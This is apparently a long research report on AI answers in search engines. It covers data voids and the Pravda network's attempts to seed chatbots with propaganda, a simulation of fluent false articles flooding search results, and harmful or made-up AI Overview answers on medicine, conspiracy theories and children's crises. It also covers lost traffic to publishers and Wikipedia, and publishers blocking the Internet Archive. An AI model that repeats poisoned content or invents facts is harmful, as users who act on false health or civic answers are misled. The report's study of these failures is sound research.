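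The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed that the claim was true or asked for an article based on it. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses but a poor way to estimate what ordinary users see. In the second study, links to Pravda sites appeared mainly on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids more than successful manipulation of the models. Their study was small, but its explanation also fits the 49ers case. A few pages may be enough to get into the answers on a subject that lacks good sources, but publishing even millions of articles seems to achieve little otherwise.

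### What search companies do about it

Google doesn't forbid machine-written text. Since March 2024, its spam policy has banned mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them, and reusing expired web addresses for the same purpose. In April 2024, Google said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. It did not publish the data behind this figure.

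A ban on all machine-written text would be hard to enforce. When He and Govindan built test sites with nine language models from 2026, their free detector missed every site from five of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The commercial version of Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages they gave it, but they estimate that checking 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with the free detector. A ban would also remove some human-written pages by mistake. The free detector classed one site as machine-written because it hosts the Bible, which language models have memorized so well that they can easily predict its text. In a study by Visokay and colleagues, the free version of Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language.

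Search engines can instead judge what a page claims. Yu and colleagues ran a second simulation in which a model wrote fluent articles with false names and numbers. When these articles made up two thirds of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places under simple word matching. Ranking the pages with a language model kept nearly all of the false articles out of the top ten. Even with word matching, the model that wrote the answers almost never cited the false articles, though the accuracy of its answers fell from 68% to 66%. Using a language model to rank pages for every search would be expensive. The false articles in the test also competed with ten ordinary pages for each query.

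In a data void, there may be no better page to rank higher, so the only safe response is not to answer. Google sometimes withholds AI Overviews for this reason, but it still showed one for the false football player. The chatbots in the EBU's test rarely declined to answer.

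## What harm have false answers done?

A false answer does harm when somebody believes it and acts on it. A resident who reads the wrong reason for a pool's closure may blame a councillor who voted to keep it open, and a patient who reads the wrong advice may skip a treatment. Proving harm requires knowing what the person read, what they did next and what they would have done otherwise, and investigators rarely know all three. Most of the evidence therefore shows only that a search engine displayed bad advice, often to a researcher or journalist who was testing it.

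*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that harm from AI health advice is largely invisible to the institutions that protect public health. When the advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the AI company's own systems, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. A short list of proven injuries is therefore weak evidence that injuries are rare, though they may be.

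### Fraud victims and poison centres

The women in the alleged 49ers fraud lost money, though nobody knows how much the false search answers contributed. A German court has held Google liable for false AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

Google launched AI Overviews in France on 23 July 2026, and French poison centres reported more calls that July and August. Calls rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille, according to *Manger du moisi, c'est grave?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by Noovo Info. People asked whether they could eat a yogurt one day past its date, or a salad that had had a slug in it. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, said callers mentioned Google, ChatGPT or a similar product in at least half of the calls. Some apologised for ringing about something that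 seemed minor, but said the AI had frightened them and given them the number to call.

The Marseille centre has a single line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. Its director, Katharina von Fabeck, said waiting times could have serious consequences for such patients. The report describes exhausted staff and two doctors who gave up their shifts in Paris, but doesn't mention any patient who was harmed. In October the centres asked the health ministry for €2 million more a year.

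The centres infer the cause from the timing and from what callers told them. The inference is reasonable. ChatGPT had been available for years before July, so the sudden rise points mainly to Google, though other causes could have contributed. The change also allows a rough comparison with the result list, since people presumably searched for old yogurt before July too, but far fewer of them called a poison centre. The answers weren't necessarily false. Critics of AI health advice usually want it to tell people to call an expert, but when the question is trivial, those calls take up the centres' time.

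### Medical advice

In January 2026 the Guardian published examples of AI Overviews that health experts considered dangerous. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Briefly's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm*, this contradicts the nutritional guidance for these patients and could increase their risk of dying. Another listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Search Engine Journal reports that the head of a cancer charity called this "completely wrong information". Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind said that some Overviews on psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

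The best-known example was a search for the normal range of liver blood tests. Google's AI Overview gave many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*. Experts said that someone with serious liver disease could compare her results with these numbers, wrongly conclude that she was healthy and miss a follow-up appointment.

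Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the Overviews linked to reputable pages and recommended expert advice. It still removed the Overviews for two liver-test queries. A spokesperson would not comment on individual removals but said Google acts when Overviews lack context, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. The removals covered only specific phrases, as Android Authority points out, so a patient who worded the question differently might still have received an Overview.

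Gizmodo found that Google now showed short excerpts from ordinary search results for the two queries whose AI answers it had removed. The excerpts identify the website a range comes from, but they can leave out age and sex just as easily as the AI answers could. Nobody seems to have checked whether patients understand their results better with the excerpts. The laboratory's own report is a safer guide than either because it normally includes the range that applies to that test.

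Google says its AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. In a later Guardian article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reported that the company plays down the warning that its medical answers may be wrong. In Britain, 115 health charities and other organisations have signed an open letter on the risk of misinformation in AI health advice, according to Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*.

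### How common is bad medical advice?

Journalists look for the worst answers, so their examples can't show how often such answers appear. *Does the Citation Matter?* comes closer to measuring that. The researchers took their questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. GPT-4.1 graded the answers using physicians' criteria, which for many questions also list specific false or dangerous statements to avoid. Google showed an Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

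| Measure | Overviews graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned for accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Points earned for completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |
| Passed a general check for false information | 861 | 93.4% |
| Made a harmful or inaccurate claim that physicians had listed | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Sent emergencies to care with suitable urgency | 413 | 94.9% |

Of the accuracy points that Overviews lost, 89% were for leaving something out and only 11% were for stating something wrong, so the accuracy score does not mean that almost half of the advice was false. The completeness score was low partly because physicians wrote the lists with longer chatbot answers in mind.

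The 22.2% is more worrying, and amounts to about 460 Overviews, or 13% of all those graded. One of the researchers' examples wrongly recommends checking a patient's blood every two weeks during treatment with a drug that can become toxic within days. Such an answer can look sensible to anyone who doesn't know the drug. The general check also missed many of these errors, and 28% of the Overviews that passed it contained a claim from the physicians' lists.

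However, the 22.2% depends on how well GPT-4.1 recognised those claims. The researchers tested the model on 3,000 answers physicians had already graded, and it agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another. But that test used HealthBench's 34 general criteria, not the warnings written for individual questions. Doctors would have to grade a sample of the Overviews to settle how reliable the figure is.

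The questions were also unusually long for a search engine, with a median of 31 words. When the researchers repeated their main analyses on single questions of no more than 44 words, the combined score for accuracy and completeness was almost the same (39.6% against 39.3%). The study doesn't cover the many people who still type only three or four words.

Overviews that linked to better pages did not reliably give better advice. A program scored the linked pages on two established checklists. The JAMA benchmarks, from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, require a page to name a qualified author, give its references, disclose conflicts of interest and carry a date. The HONcode is a certification scheme for health websites, and the program used two of its criteria, whether a qualified person or recognised institution is responsible for the page and whether the page supports the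 patient's doctor instead of replacing her. Overviews with higher HONcode scores gave slightly better advice (a correlation of 0.10, where 1 is a perfect match), and those with higher JAMA scores gave slightly worse advice (−0.05). Both correlations are too small to help a patient choose which answer to trust.

The linked pages often did not support the advice. By the researchers' corrected estimate, they supported 56.7% of the statements that could be checked. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though none of its linked pages gave that instruction. Overviews without any links were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). Much of this gap came from long questions. Among short questions, the shares were 7.5% for high-risk and 4.3% for low-risk.

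The study can't show whether replacing the result list with an Overview made anyone's medical information worse. The list's top five pages came from slightly better sources, but the researchers did not grade the advice on those pages. A patient might also open only one of them, or misunderstand it.

### Pregnancy and baby care

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) made a partial comparison between Google's AI answers, called AI Overviews, and the older featured snippets, which are passages copied from a web page and displayed prominently among the results. They asked Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, taken from a public collection of real Bing searches. People, not a language model, judged the answers on nearly every measure.

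AI Overviews appeared for 84% of searches, featured snippets for 33%, and both for 22%. When both appeared, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases, so a parent saw two conflicting answers on the same page in roughly one search in 14. They were inconsistent in 41% of cases when the researchers compared only the sentences Google had highlighted. At least one of the two answers must often have been wrong or incomplete, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which.

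Only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of featured snippets contained a medical safeguard, such as advice to ask a doctor. A low rate is not necessarily a problem, because many questions about babies don't call for a safeguard, and the French poison centres have dealt with the consequences of a search engine referring people too readily. The snippets also drew more heavily on businesses and shops than the AI Overviews did. On these measures, the AI Overview was at least as good as the older format, though Hu and colleagues did not test what parents would learn from opening the ordinary results.

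Bad advice on these subjects could reach people who act on it. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 85% of pregnant women had searched Google for information about pregnancy. More than 80% said what they found online had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, and only 42% reported checking it with a doctor.

Reassuringly, the researchers found no sign that AI Overviews simply gave the answer that a question's wording suggested. They tested positive, neutral and negative wordings, for example by asking whether something was safe or unsafe.

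### Conspiracy theories

The wording of searches mattered in an Australian study of conspiracy theories. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) compared neutral searches with searches a believer might make, using examples from online forums and Google Trends. They saved the first page of Google results over one week in January 2026.

They chose two theories. Believers in chemtrails think that the white trails behind aircraft come from a secret programme to change the weather or climate. The other theory concerns 15-minute cities, a planning model in which people live close to shops, schools and other services. Its believers think a global elite wants to use such plans to monitor residents and control their movements.

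AI Overviews rarely mentioned the chemtrail theory, and they generally rejected it when the search suggested that the user believed it. For 15-minute cities, however, 12.5% of the Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The answers changed most when a search used a believer's vocabulary or referred to a less familiar part of a theory, as in "15 minute city segregation" instead of "15-minute cities". Even Overviews that rejected a theory often just called it misinformation without giving evidence.

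A Google spokesperson said that AI Overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". This matching probably explains the effect, because the words believers use appear mostly on believers' pages, and a search that uses them brings those pages into the model's input. Critics had also complained about chemtrails in Google's results as early as 2015, and the company then lowered the rank of problematic pages. The theory about 15-minute cities is newer, so reliable websites have had less time to answer each of its claims. Word matching may also explain why Hu and colleagues found no such effect, since searches with "safe" and "unsafe" both lead to ordinary medical pages.

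The 12.5% figure needs some caution because it isn't always easy to tell a false claim from a fair debate. In the example the researchers quote, the Overview describes critics who think technology in cities blurs "the lines between convenience and surveillance". Some people hold that view without believing in a global plot. The study also didn't test whether anyone who read the Overviews came to believe the theory.

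The result list had similar problems. Searches phrased the way a believer would phrase them returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. An Overview with a weak rebuttal may well be better than a conspiracy video at the top of the list. But an Overview that treats the theory as reasonable may be worse than a list in which the reader can see who is making each claim. Kasianenko and colleagues compared what the two formats contained and did not measure how they affected readers.

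### Children

Children are less able than most adults to recognise a bad answer. According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), 75% of American teenagers and children aged about eight to twelve use the AI answers in search results. The American nonprofit tested AI Overviews and AI Mode between 19 May and 1 July 2026. Its researchers set up accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, with Google's filter for explicit content switched on, and ran more than 2,600 searches and messages. They rated both products "Unacceptable Risk", their lowest rating.

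Their most serious finding concerns children in a mental health crisis. The researchers selected 214 prompts for each product that clearly called for a hotline or a referral to medical care. AI Overviews supplied one in 58% of cases and AI Mode in 77%, while the organisation requires 95%. Some answers gave a number that no longer worked. Both products sometimes recommended the helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association, which closed in 2023.

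AI Mode did better partly because it takes earlier messages into account. When a tester searched for extreme weight loss and then asked about a red mark on their knuckles, AI Mode flagged a possible sign of an eating disorder and urged emergency care, while the AI Overview listed skin conditions. Common Sense Media reasonably concludes that Google already has safer technology than it uses in AI Overviews.

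The researchers also asked about events that never happened, such as a Supreme Court ruling "last Thursday" on student data. AI Mode rejected the false premise about 80% of the time and AI Overviews about 50%. For the imaginary ruling, the AI Overview named a defendant and reported a unanimous decision. A pupil writing about the court could copy this into an essay without noticing anything odd. On questions with known answers, such as who holds an office, AI Overviews were right 85% to 90% of the time.

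A product gets the lowest overall rating if a severe failure occurs often enough, however well it does elsewhere. This makes sense for a warning to parents, but the rating doesn't measure how often children receive harmful answers. The testers wrote many of the prompts to look for failures, and some were personal statements that children may be more likely to type into a chatbot than into Google.

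Common Sense Media considers the crisis support box in Google's ordinary results safer than AI text, because people have checked the box's contents. But its researchers did not measure how often the box would have appeared for the same prompts in a search without AI. Links alone can also be unsafe for a child. After one message that hinted at suicidal thoughts, AI Mode returned only links, two of which led to forums where users discuss such thoughts.

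Google saw a draft before publication and said it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but the testers had not verified those changes. The company also disputed the assessment's claims in a statement to the press on the day the assessment received wide coverage (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). Parents can block Google Search entirely, but no setting lets a child use it without the AI answers.

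## Do readers still reach the sources, and what happens to the sources if they do not?

Few readers open the pages that an AI answer links to, and people visit fewer websites of any kind when Google shows an AI Overview. The best evidence comes from an experiment that hid the Overviews from some users.

### An experiment with hidden Overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly assigned 396 of them to ordinary Google Search and 374 to a version without AI Overviews, in which it removed each Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether anything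 had changed.

The two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google produced an Overview for about 42% of them. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who didn't see it, so the Overviews reduced clicks by 38%. They also raised the share of searches that ended without a click from 54% to 72%, an increase of a third. A June 2026 revision of the paper estimated the reduction in clicks at 39.8% and the increase in searches without a click at 34.5%, according to PPC Land.

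When Google produced no Overview for the extension to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search). Some other difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

The 38% applies only to searches with an Overview. Across all searches, people clicked 0.52 times per search with Overviews and 0.64 times without them, so websites lost about 19% of their clicks. The loss would grow if Google showed Overviews more often.

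Nearly all of the loss came from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. The top Overviews roughly halved clicks on the first ordinary result, while those further down made no difference. Moving an Overview down the page might not bring the clicks back, because Google may use the lower position for different kinds of questions.

After two weeks, both groups gave almost identical ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easily they had found it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visitors away from publishers without measurably improving search for users. But the survey could miss small benefits, since someone who saves ten seconds on a search may not rate Google more highly two weeks later. The experiment also didn't test which group found more correct answers.

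The extension sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode for every search. They clicked only 0.36 times per search, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. They were also less satisfied than the other groups. However, many left the study or installed other software to get the ordinary results back, so those who stayed are not a fair sample. People who choose AI Mode themselves may also like it better.

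### What people do after a search

A Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in a more representative group. It analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, when 18% of their searches produced an Overview.

| What people did next | Pages with an Overview | Pages without one |
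|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Chapekis and colleagues did not assign the Overviews at random, so people may click less because of the kinds of questions that trigger them. The differences remained when the researchers accounted for the wording and length of each search and for each person's habits. People made the searches in March, but the researchers had to repeat them in April to see which ones produced an Overview, and Google may have shown some people a different page the first time. The experiment supports the view that the Overviews themselves caused much of the difference.

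AI answers are not the main reason people stay on Google, though. Many only want the weather or the spelling of a word. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of all searches ended that way even when the extension hid the Overviews.

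An AI answer can also lead readers to a wider range of articles. In October and November 2024, the Washington Post randomly showed 10,922 readers an AI answer above its site search results, with links to up to five of its articles, while 26,639 readers saw only the results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased the overlap in what they read. But these readers were already on the newspaper's site, whereas a reader who stops at Google's Overview may never visit a publisher's site.

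### Trust without checking

Readers who don't open the sources have to rely on the answer. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 2,004 people looked at mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms.

People who read a summary held attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to it than people who saw no summary. A shift that large would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Summaries that stressed harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. The shift in attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

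These summaries were deliberately one-sided. Grossman and colleagues found that only a third of Google's Overviews on debate questions opened by taking a side, so many real Overviews are probably less persuasive. But even a small effect on each reader could matter, because 65% of American adults at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search results, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*.

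A summary that changes readers' attitudes may still be right. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) tested whether people answered health questions correctly after using different search pages. They did worse when the AI Overview contained a wrong answer, and they opened few pages. Earlier research on featured snippets found the same, so people seem to trust whatever appears most prominently, whether or not a language model wrote it.

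Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans the same information either as an AI answer or as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted it less as an AI answer. Adding links raised their trust, and did so just as much when the links were broken, wrong or invented. This suggests that many readers treat the presence of a link as evidence in itself. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, studied 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot and also found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy, even though participants didn't feel a need to check them. When participants did check facts, they often turned to the same sources Copilot had used.

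People might learn to distrust a bad source, but only if they find out it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with a chat assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so participants did not learn to distrust the assistant that was always wrong.

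The questions were so hard that people in a trial run got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. A chat assistant also has more chances to persuade than a short Overview. But the experiment resembles searching for an obscure fact in one important way, because someone who reads the wrong reason for a swimming pool's closure will seldom find out later that it was wrong.

### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

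Wikipedia is a useful test of how AI Overviews affect sources because they often cite it and it publishes detailed traffic figures. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimate that Overviews reduced visits from search engines to English Wikipedia by about 5%.

Visits can rise or fall for many reasons, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without Overviews. They compared English articles with their German and French versions, before and after Google introduced Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Comparing the same articles accounts for lasting differences in how popular each subject is, and comparing the same months accounts for events that affect every language, such as a seasonal drop in searches.

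For example, if visits to the English article on the French Revolution fell by 15% and visits to the German one fell by 10%, the English article would have kept 85% of its visits and the German one 90%. Dividing 85 by 90 gives 0.944, so the estimated effect would be a 5.6% loss.

Visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. Each comparison covered roughly 500,000 articles.

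A February 2026 version of the study reported a loss of about 15%, which Xu and colleagues cite in their study of AI Overviews. That version counted all page views, not just visits from search engines, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. In the revised study, a comparison with Japanese alone still shows a loss of 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give this result less weight because the Japanese edition has a different audience and the comparison covers a shorter period. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

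The method works only if English visits would otherwise have followed the same trend as German and French ones. The researchers tested this by pretending that Google had introduced Overviews in March 2024, and found no significant drop. But another change could have affected English readers around the time of the real launch. If English speakers took up ChatGPT faster than German and French speakers in those months, for instance, some of the loss would be due to ChatGPT.

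The 5% is also an average that includes many readers Overviews did not affect, because many English Wikipedia readers live outside the United States and most searches did not produce an Overview. The loss was probably larger among searches that did.

### Fewer visits to publishers

Publishers' own figures also point to a loss of visits, but they are weaker evidence of its cause. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the median publisher received 10% fewer visits from Google Search than a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported a decline as a gain. The association has an interest in showing harm, and the survey had no comparison group to separate the effect of Overviews from other changes during the year.

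Some sites have fared much worse. The music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. But these cases get attention because they are extreme, so they don't show what happened to a typical site.

UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews can't explain the whole decline, because most of that period came before they launched. Chatbots have replaced some searches altogether, and Google's ranking updates can move a site up or down within days. Google was also answering some questions on its own page with featured snippets long before AI Overviews. Local newspapers had already been losing advertisers to the internet for two decades.

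Lost visits most directly hurt sites that earn money from each visit. Xu and colleagues checked the pages that Overviews cited and found display advertising on 50.6% of them. The true share is higher, because they counted pages on Facebook, Reddit and other social platforms as having no advertisements. The measured share was 60% for sports, 37% for politics and 28% for health. A page without advertisements may still depend on visits, for instance if its publisher sells subscriptions, but a government page does not.

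Xu and colleagues also argue that Google keeps its own advertising income while publishers lose theirs. Their evidence for this is weak, since only 2% of their result pages with Overviews had Google advertisements. Trending searches are rarely about shopping, where advertisements are more common. Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports the argument better, because Overviews did not noticeably reduce clicks on advertisements, though the researchers could have missed a small effect.

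### How lost visits could thin the record

The fear that lost visits will thin the factual record rests on several steps, and the evidence becomes weaker with each one.

The experiment shows that AI answers reduce visits to the sites they draw on among desktop users in the United States. The Wikipedia study makes it likely that they also reduce visits to Wikipedia.

Fewer visits almost always mean less income for a site that depends on advertising, but the amounts may be small. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assume that a publisher earns between about $9 and $31 per thousand page views. At those rates, a local newspaper that loses 10,000 visits a month loses between $90 and $310 a month. That alone wouldn't force it to lay off a reporter, though some of the lost visitors might have become subscribers. A national publisher that loses millions of visits would lose far more money.

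Wikipedia has no advertisements, so the concern there is that volunteers might do less if readers stop coming. Earlier research suggests that people are more willing to write and maintain articles when more people read them, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not measure whether editors did less. They also cite research that found language models had reduced knowledge sharing on public question-and-answer sites. This is closer to direct evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI answers in search.

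Publishers with less income may then produce less original reporting. Business Insider's job cuts followed a loss of search traffic, but a publisher can also respond by raising prices, finding other readers or cutting something other than reporting. Nobody seems to have tested whether the publishers that lost the most visits to Overviews then published less. Such a study would have to separate the effect of AI answers from other pressures on the news business.

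In the last step, AI answers get worse because they have fewer good pages to draw on. Xu and colleagues describe a loop in which weaker sources lead to more unsupported claims, which reduce the incentive to invest in original work. This loop is an inference, and part of it conflicts with their own finding that the credibility of the sources had little relation to the share of supported claims. Answers based on worse pages could still be less accurate, though.

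The argument is more convincing for subjects that few publishers cover. Many publishers cover the US Congress, but a small town may have only one newspaper. A small average loss of visits could hide serious damage to such papers.

### Google's reply

According to Nolan (2025) in Fortune, Google has "continually brushed off concerns" about lost traffic. The company argues that people search more when they have AI answers, and that those who do click are more interested in what they find. If so, a site could receive fewer clicks per search and be no worse off.

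The experiment tested both parts of this argument. People with Overviews did not make significantly more searches than those without. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that the two groups also spent similar amounts of time on the sites they visited and were about equally likely to leave straight away. This is good evidence against the claim that Overviews bring publishers better visitors, at least on desktop computers.

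The evidence on the number of searches is less conclusive, because two weeks may be too short for people to change how often they use Google. Pichai's claim that AI has brought the fastest growth in queries in five years could also be true. But searches would have to grow by about 23% to make up for the fall from 0.64 to 0.52 clicks per search, and AI answers would have to cause that growth. Even then, the additional visits might go to different sites from the ones that lost readers.

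Reid claims that a link inside an Overview gets more clicks than the same page would as an ordinary result. This could also be true even if there is a large overall loss of clicks, because a few cited pages may gain while the rest of the result list loses more. According to Agarwal and Sen, links inside Overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

Google doesn't appear to have released the data outsiders would need to test its claims, so Agarwal and Sen had to build a browser extension, and Pew had to pay for a panel of volunteers. Xu and colleagues want Google to give independent researchers regular access to data, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan call for traffic reports that outsiders can audit. Google could settle much of the dispute by switching Overviews off for a random group of users for several months and publishing how many searches they made, how often they clicked and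 which kinds of sites they reached.

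## Why are web archives losing pages?

When a newspaper closes or deletes an article, a web archive may hold the only copy the public can still read. Since 2025, hundreds of news sites, most of them local American papers, have blocked the Internet Archive. They fear that AI companies will use its Wayback Machine to take their articles without permission or payment. The blocks mainly stop the archive from saving new pages, though some publishers have also had it hide copies it made years ago.

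### How a web archive works

A web archive uses a crawler, as a search engine does, but it keeps every copy the crawler collects, along with the date and time. A reader can enter a page's address in the Wayback Machine, pick a date and see the page roughly as it looked then.

Comparing two copies of a web page shows what changed. If a council's statement about a swimming pool includes an engineer's warning in a March copy but not in a June copy, somebody removed the warning between those dates, though the copies don't show who or why. Reporters can no longer use Google's cached copies for such comparisons.

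The Wayback Machine has saved pages since 1996 and now holds more than 1 trillion, according to the Internet Archive's *Keep the News in the Wayback Machine* (2026). OPB (2025), an American public broadcaster, reported that the nonprofit adds about a billion web addresses a day. The archive still has many gaps. For example, if someone edits a page and reverses the edit before the archive next saves it, the archive has no record of the change.

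### How quickly pages disappear

For the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) tried in October 2023 to open just under a million web pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of the pages from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. Price (2024), in *New Report From Pew Research*, quotes the researchers' finding that in most cases the website still worked and only the individual page had gone. A newspaper's old reports can therefore disappear while its website stays online.

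The study counted a page as gone only if it no longer existed. A page that still opened but had completely different text counted as surviving, so the figures understate how much of the original text has vanished. However, many of the lost pages were probably expired advertisements or old shop listings that few people will miss.

Dead links also make surviving pages harder to check. ISSN's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) summarises Pew's findings that 23% of news pages and 21% of government pages had broken links, and that 54% of Wikipedia pages had at least one dead link in their references. In *Lost, But Preserved*, Alam (2025) cites research that found 25% of about 2 million links from New York Times articles to specific pages on other sites no longer worked. He also cites an Ahrefs estimate that at least 66.5% of links from the previous nine years were dead. One deleted page can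 count many times in that estimate because it counts links rather than pages.

The newest figures come from the Internet Archive, which looked for Pew's missing pages in its own collection and seems to have found about three fifths of them. Archivarix's *How long does a web page live* reports from this analysis that the archive reduces the loss from about one page in four to one in ten, which means it holds about 15% of all the pages sampled. A post on bubbles.town quotes similar figures from a book the archive published, with 26% of pages gone and 16% restored. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) instead says that roughly 15% of the dead pages were rescued, but this seems to be a mistake in the summary.

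The Wayback Machine seems to have saved most of the dead pages in Pew's sample. The share saved across the whole web may be lower, because Pew took its sample from Common Crawl, which contains only pages a crawler had already found.

### How the blocks spread

Reddit, a discussion forum site, announced in August 2025 that it would block the Wayback Machine. It sells AI companies access to its users' posts, and said some companies had been taking posts from the archive instead. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* describes the block as a way of protecting those sales.

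The New York Times then barred the archive's main crawler at the end of 2025. It had barred another crawler, ia_archiver, since at least September 2023, as The Intercept (2023) reported, but the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, says his service doesn't use that crawler. According to Save the Archive (2026), a petition against the blocks, the Times told the archive to stop in February 2026. The newspaper may have acted in several steps.

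In January 2026, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news websites. Of these, 241 sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of four crawlers associated with the archive. USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper chain, owned about 210 of the 241 (87%). It also owned about 210 of all the sites in the database (18%), so nearly all its sites there had the rule, compared with only about 30 sites with other owners.

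The other chains then began limiting access too. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, counted 382 sites doing so in May, 342 of them local news outlets in the United States. Many belonged to USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group or Tribune Publishing, five of the country's seven largest owners of local papers. The hedge fund Alden Global Capital owns MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. According to heise online's *Fighting AI training*, the list also included El País and Le Monde but no German sites.

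The rise from 241 to 382 probably exaggerates how fast the blocks spread, because Deck and Tameez searched more thoroughly the second time. They added three crawler names to their search and found some of the additional sites by checking robots.txt files themselves. Their total also includes sites that block only a crawler the archive says it doesn't use. Those publishers meant to block the Wayback Machine but may not have succeeded. However, a count based on robots.txt misses any publisher that blocks the archive by other means.

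By June 2026 more than 20,000 people had signed a petition asking the Times, The Atlantic and USA Today to relent, according to Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a count since May, and as of early December none of the three appears to have announced a policy change.

### Requests, hard blocks and hidden copies

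A robots.txt rule is a request that a crawler's operator can ignore. The Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would no longer follow such rules in every case, but heise online found that it seems to be following recent ones.

In a hard block, the website's servers detect the crawler and don't send it the page, so the block doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation. The Times uses both methods.

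The Guardian chose a milder approach after its logs showed frequent visits from the archive's crawler. It withdrew its material from the archive's APIs, which let programs request data in bulk. It also had its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's URL search, though its home pages and topic pages still appear. These steps limit what people can get from the archive, but they don't in themselves stop it from saving articles. If it keeps saving them, the Guardian could later make the hidden copies public, whereas a hard block leaves no copies to release.

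Some publishers have also had archives hide older copies of their pages. Anyone who looks up the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. paper in Iowa, gets a message that the Wayback Machine has excluded the address. The archive may still have the files, but readers can't open them.

### The publishers' case

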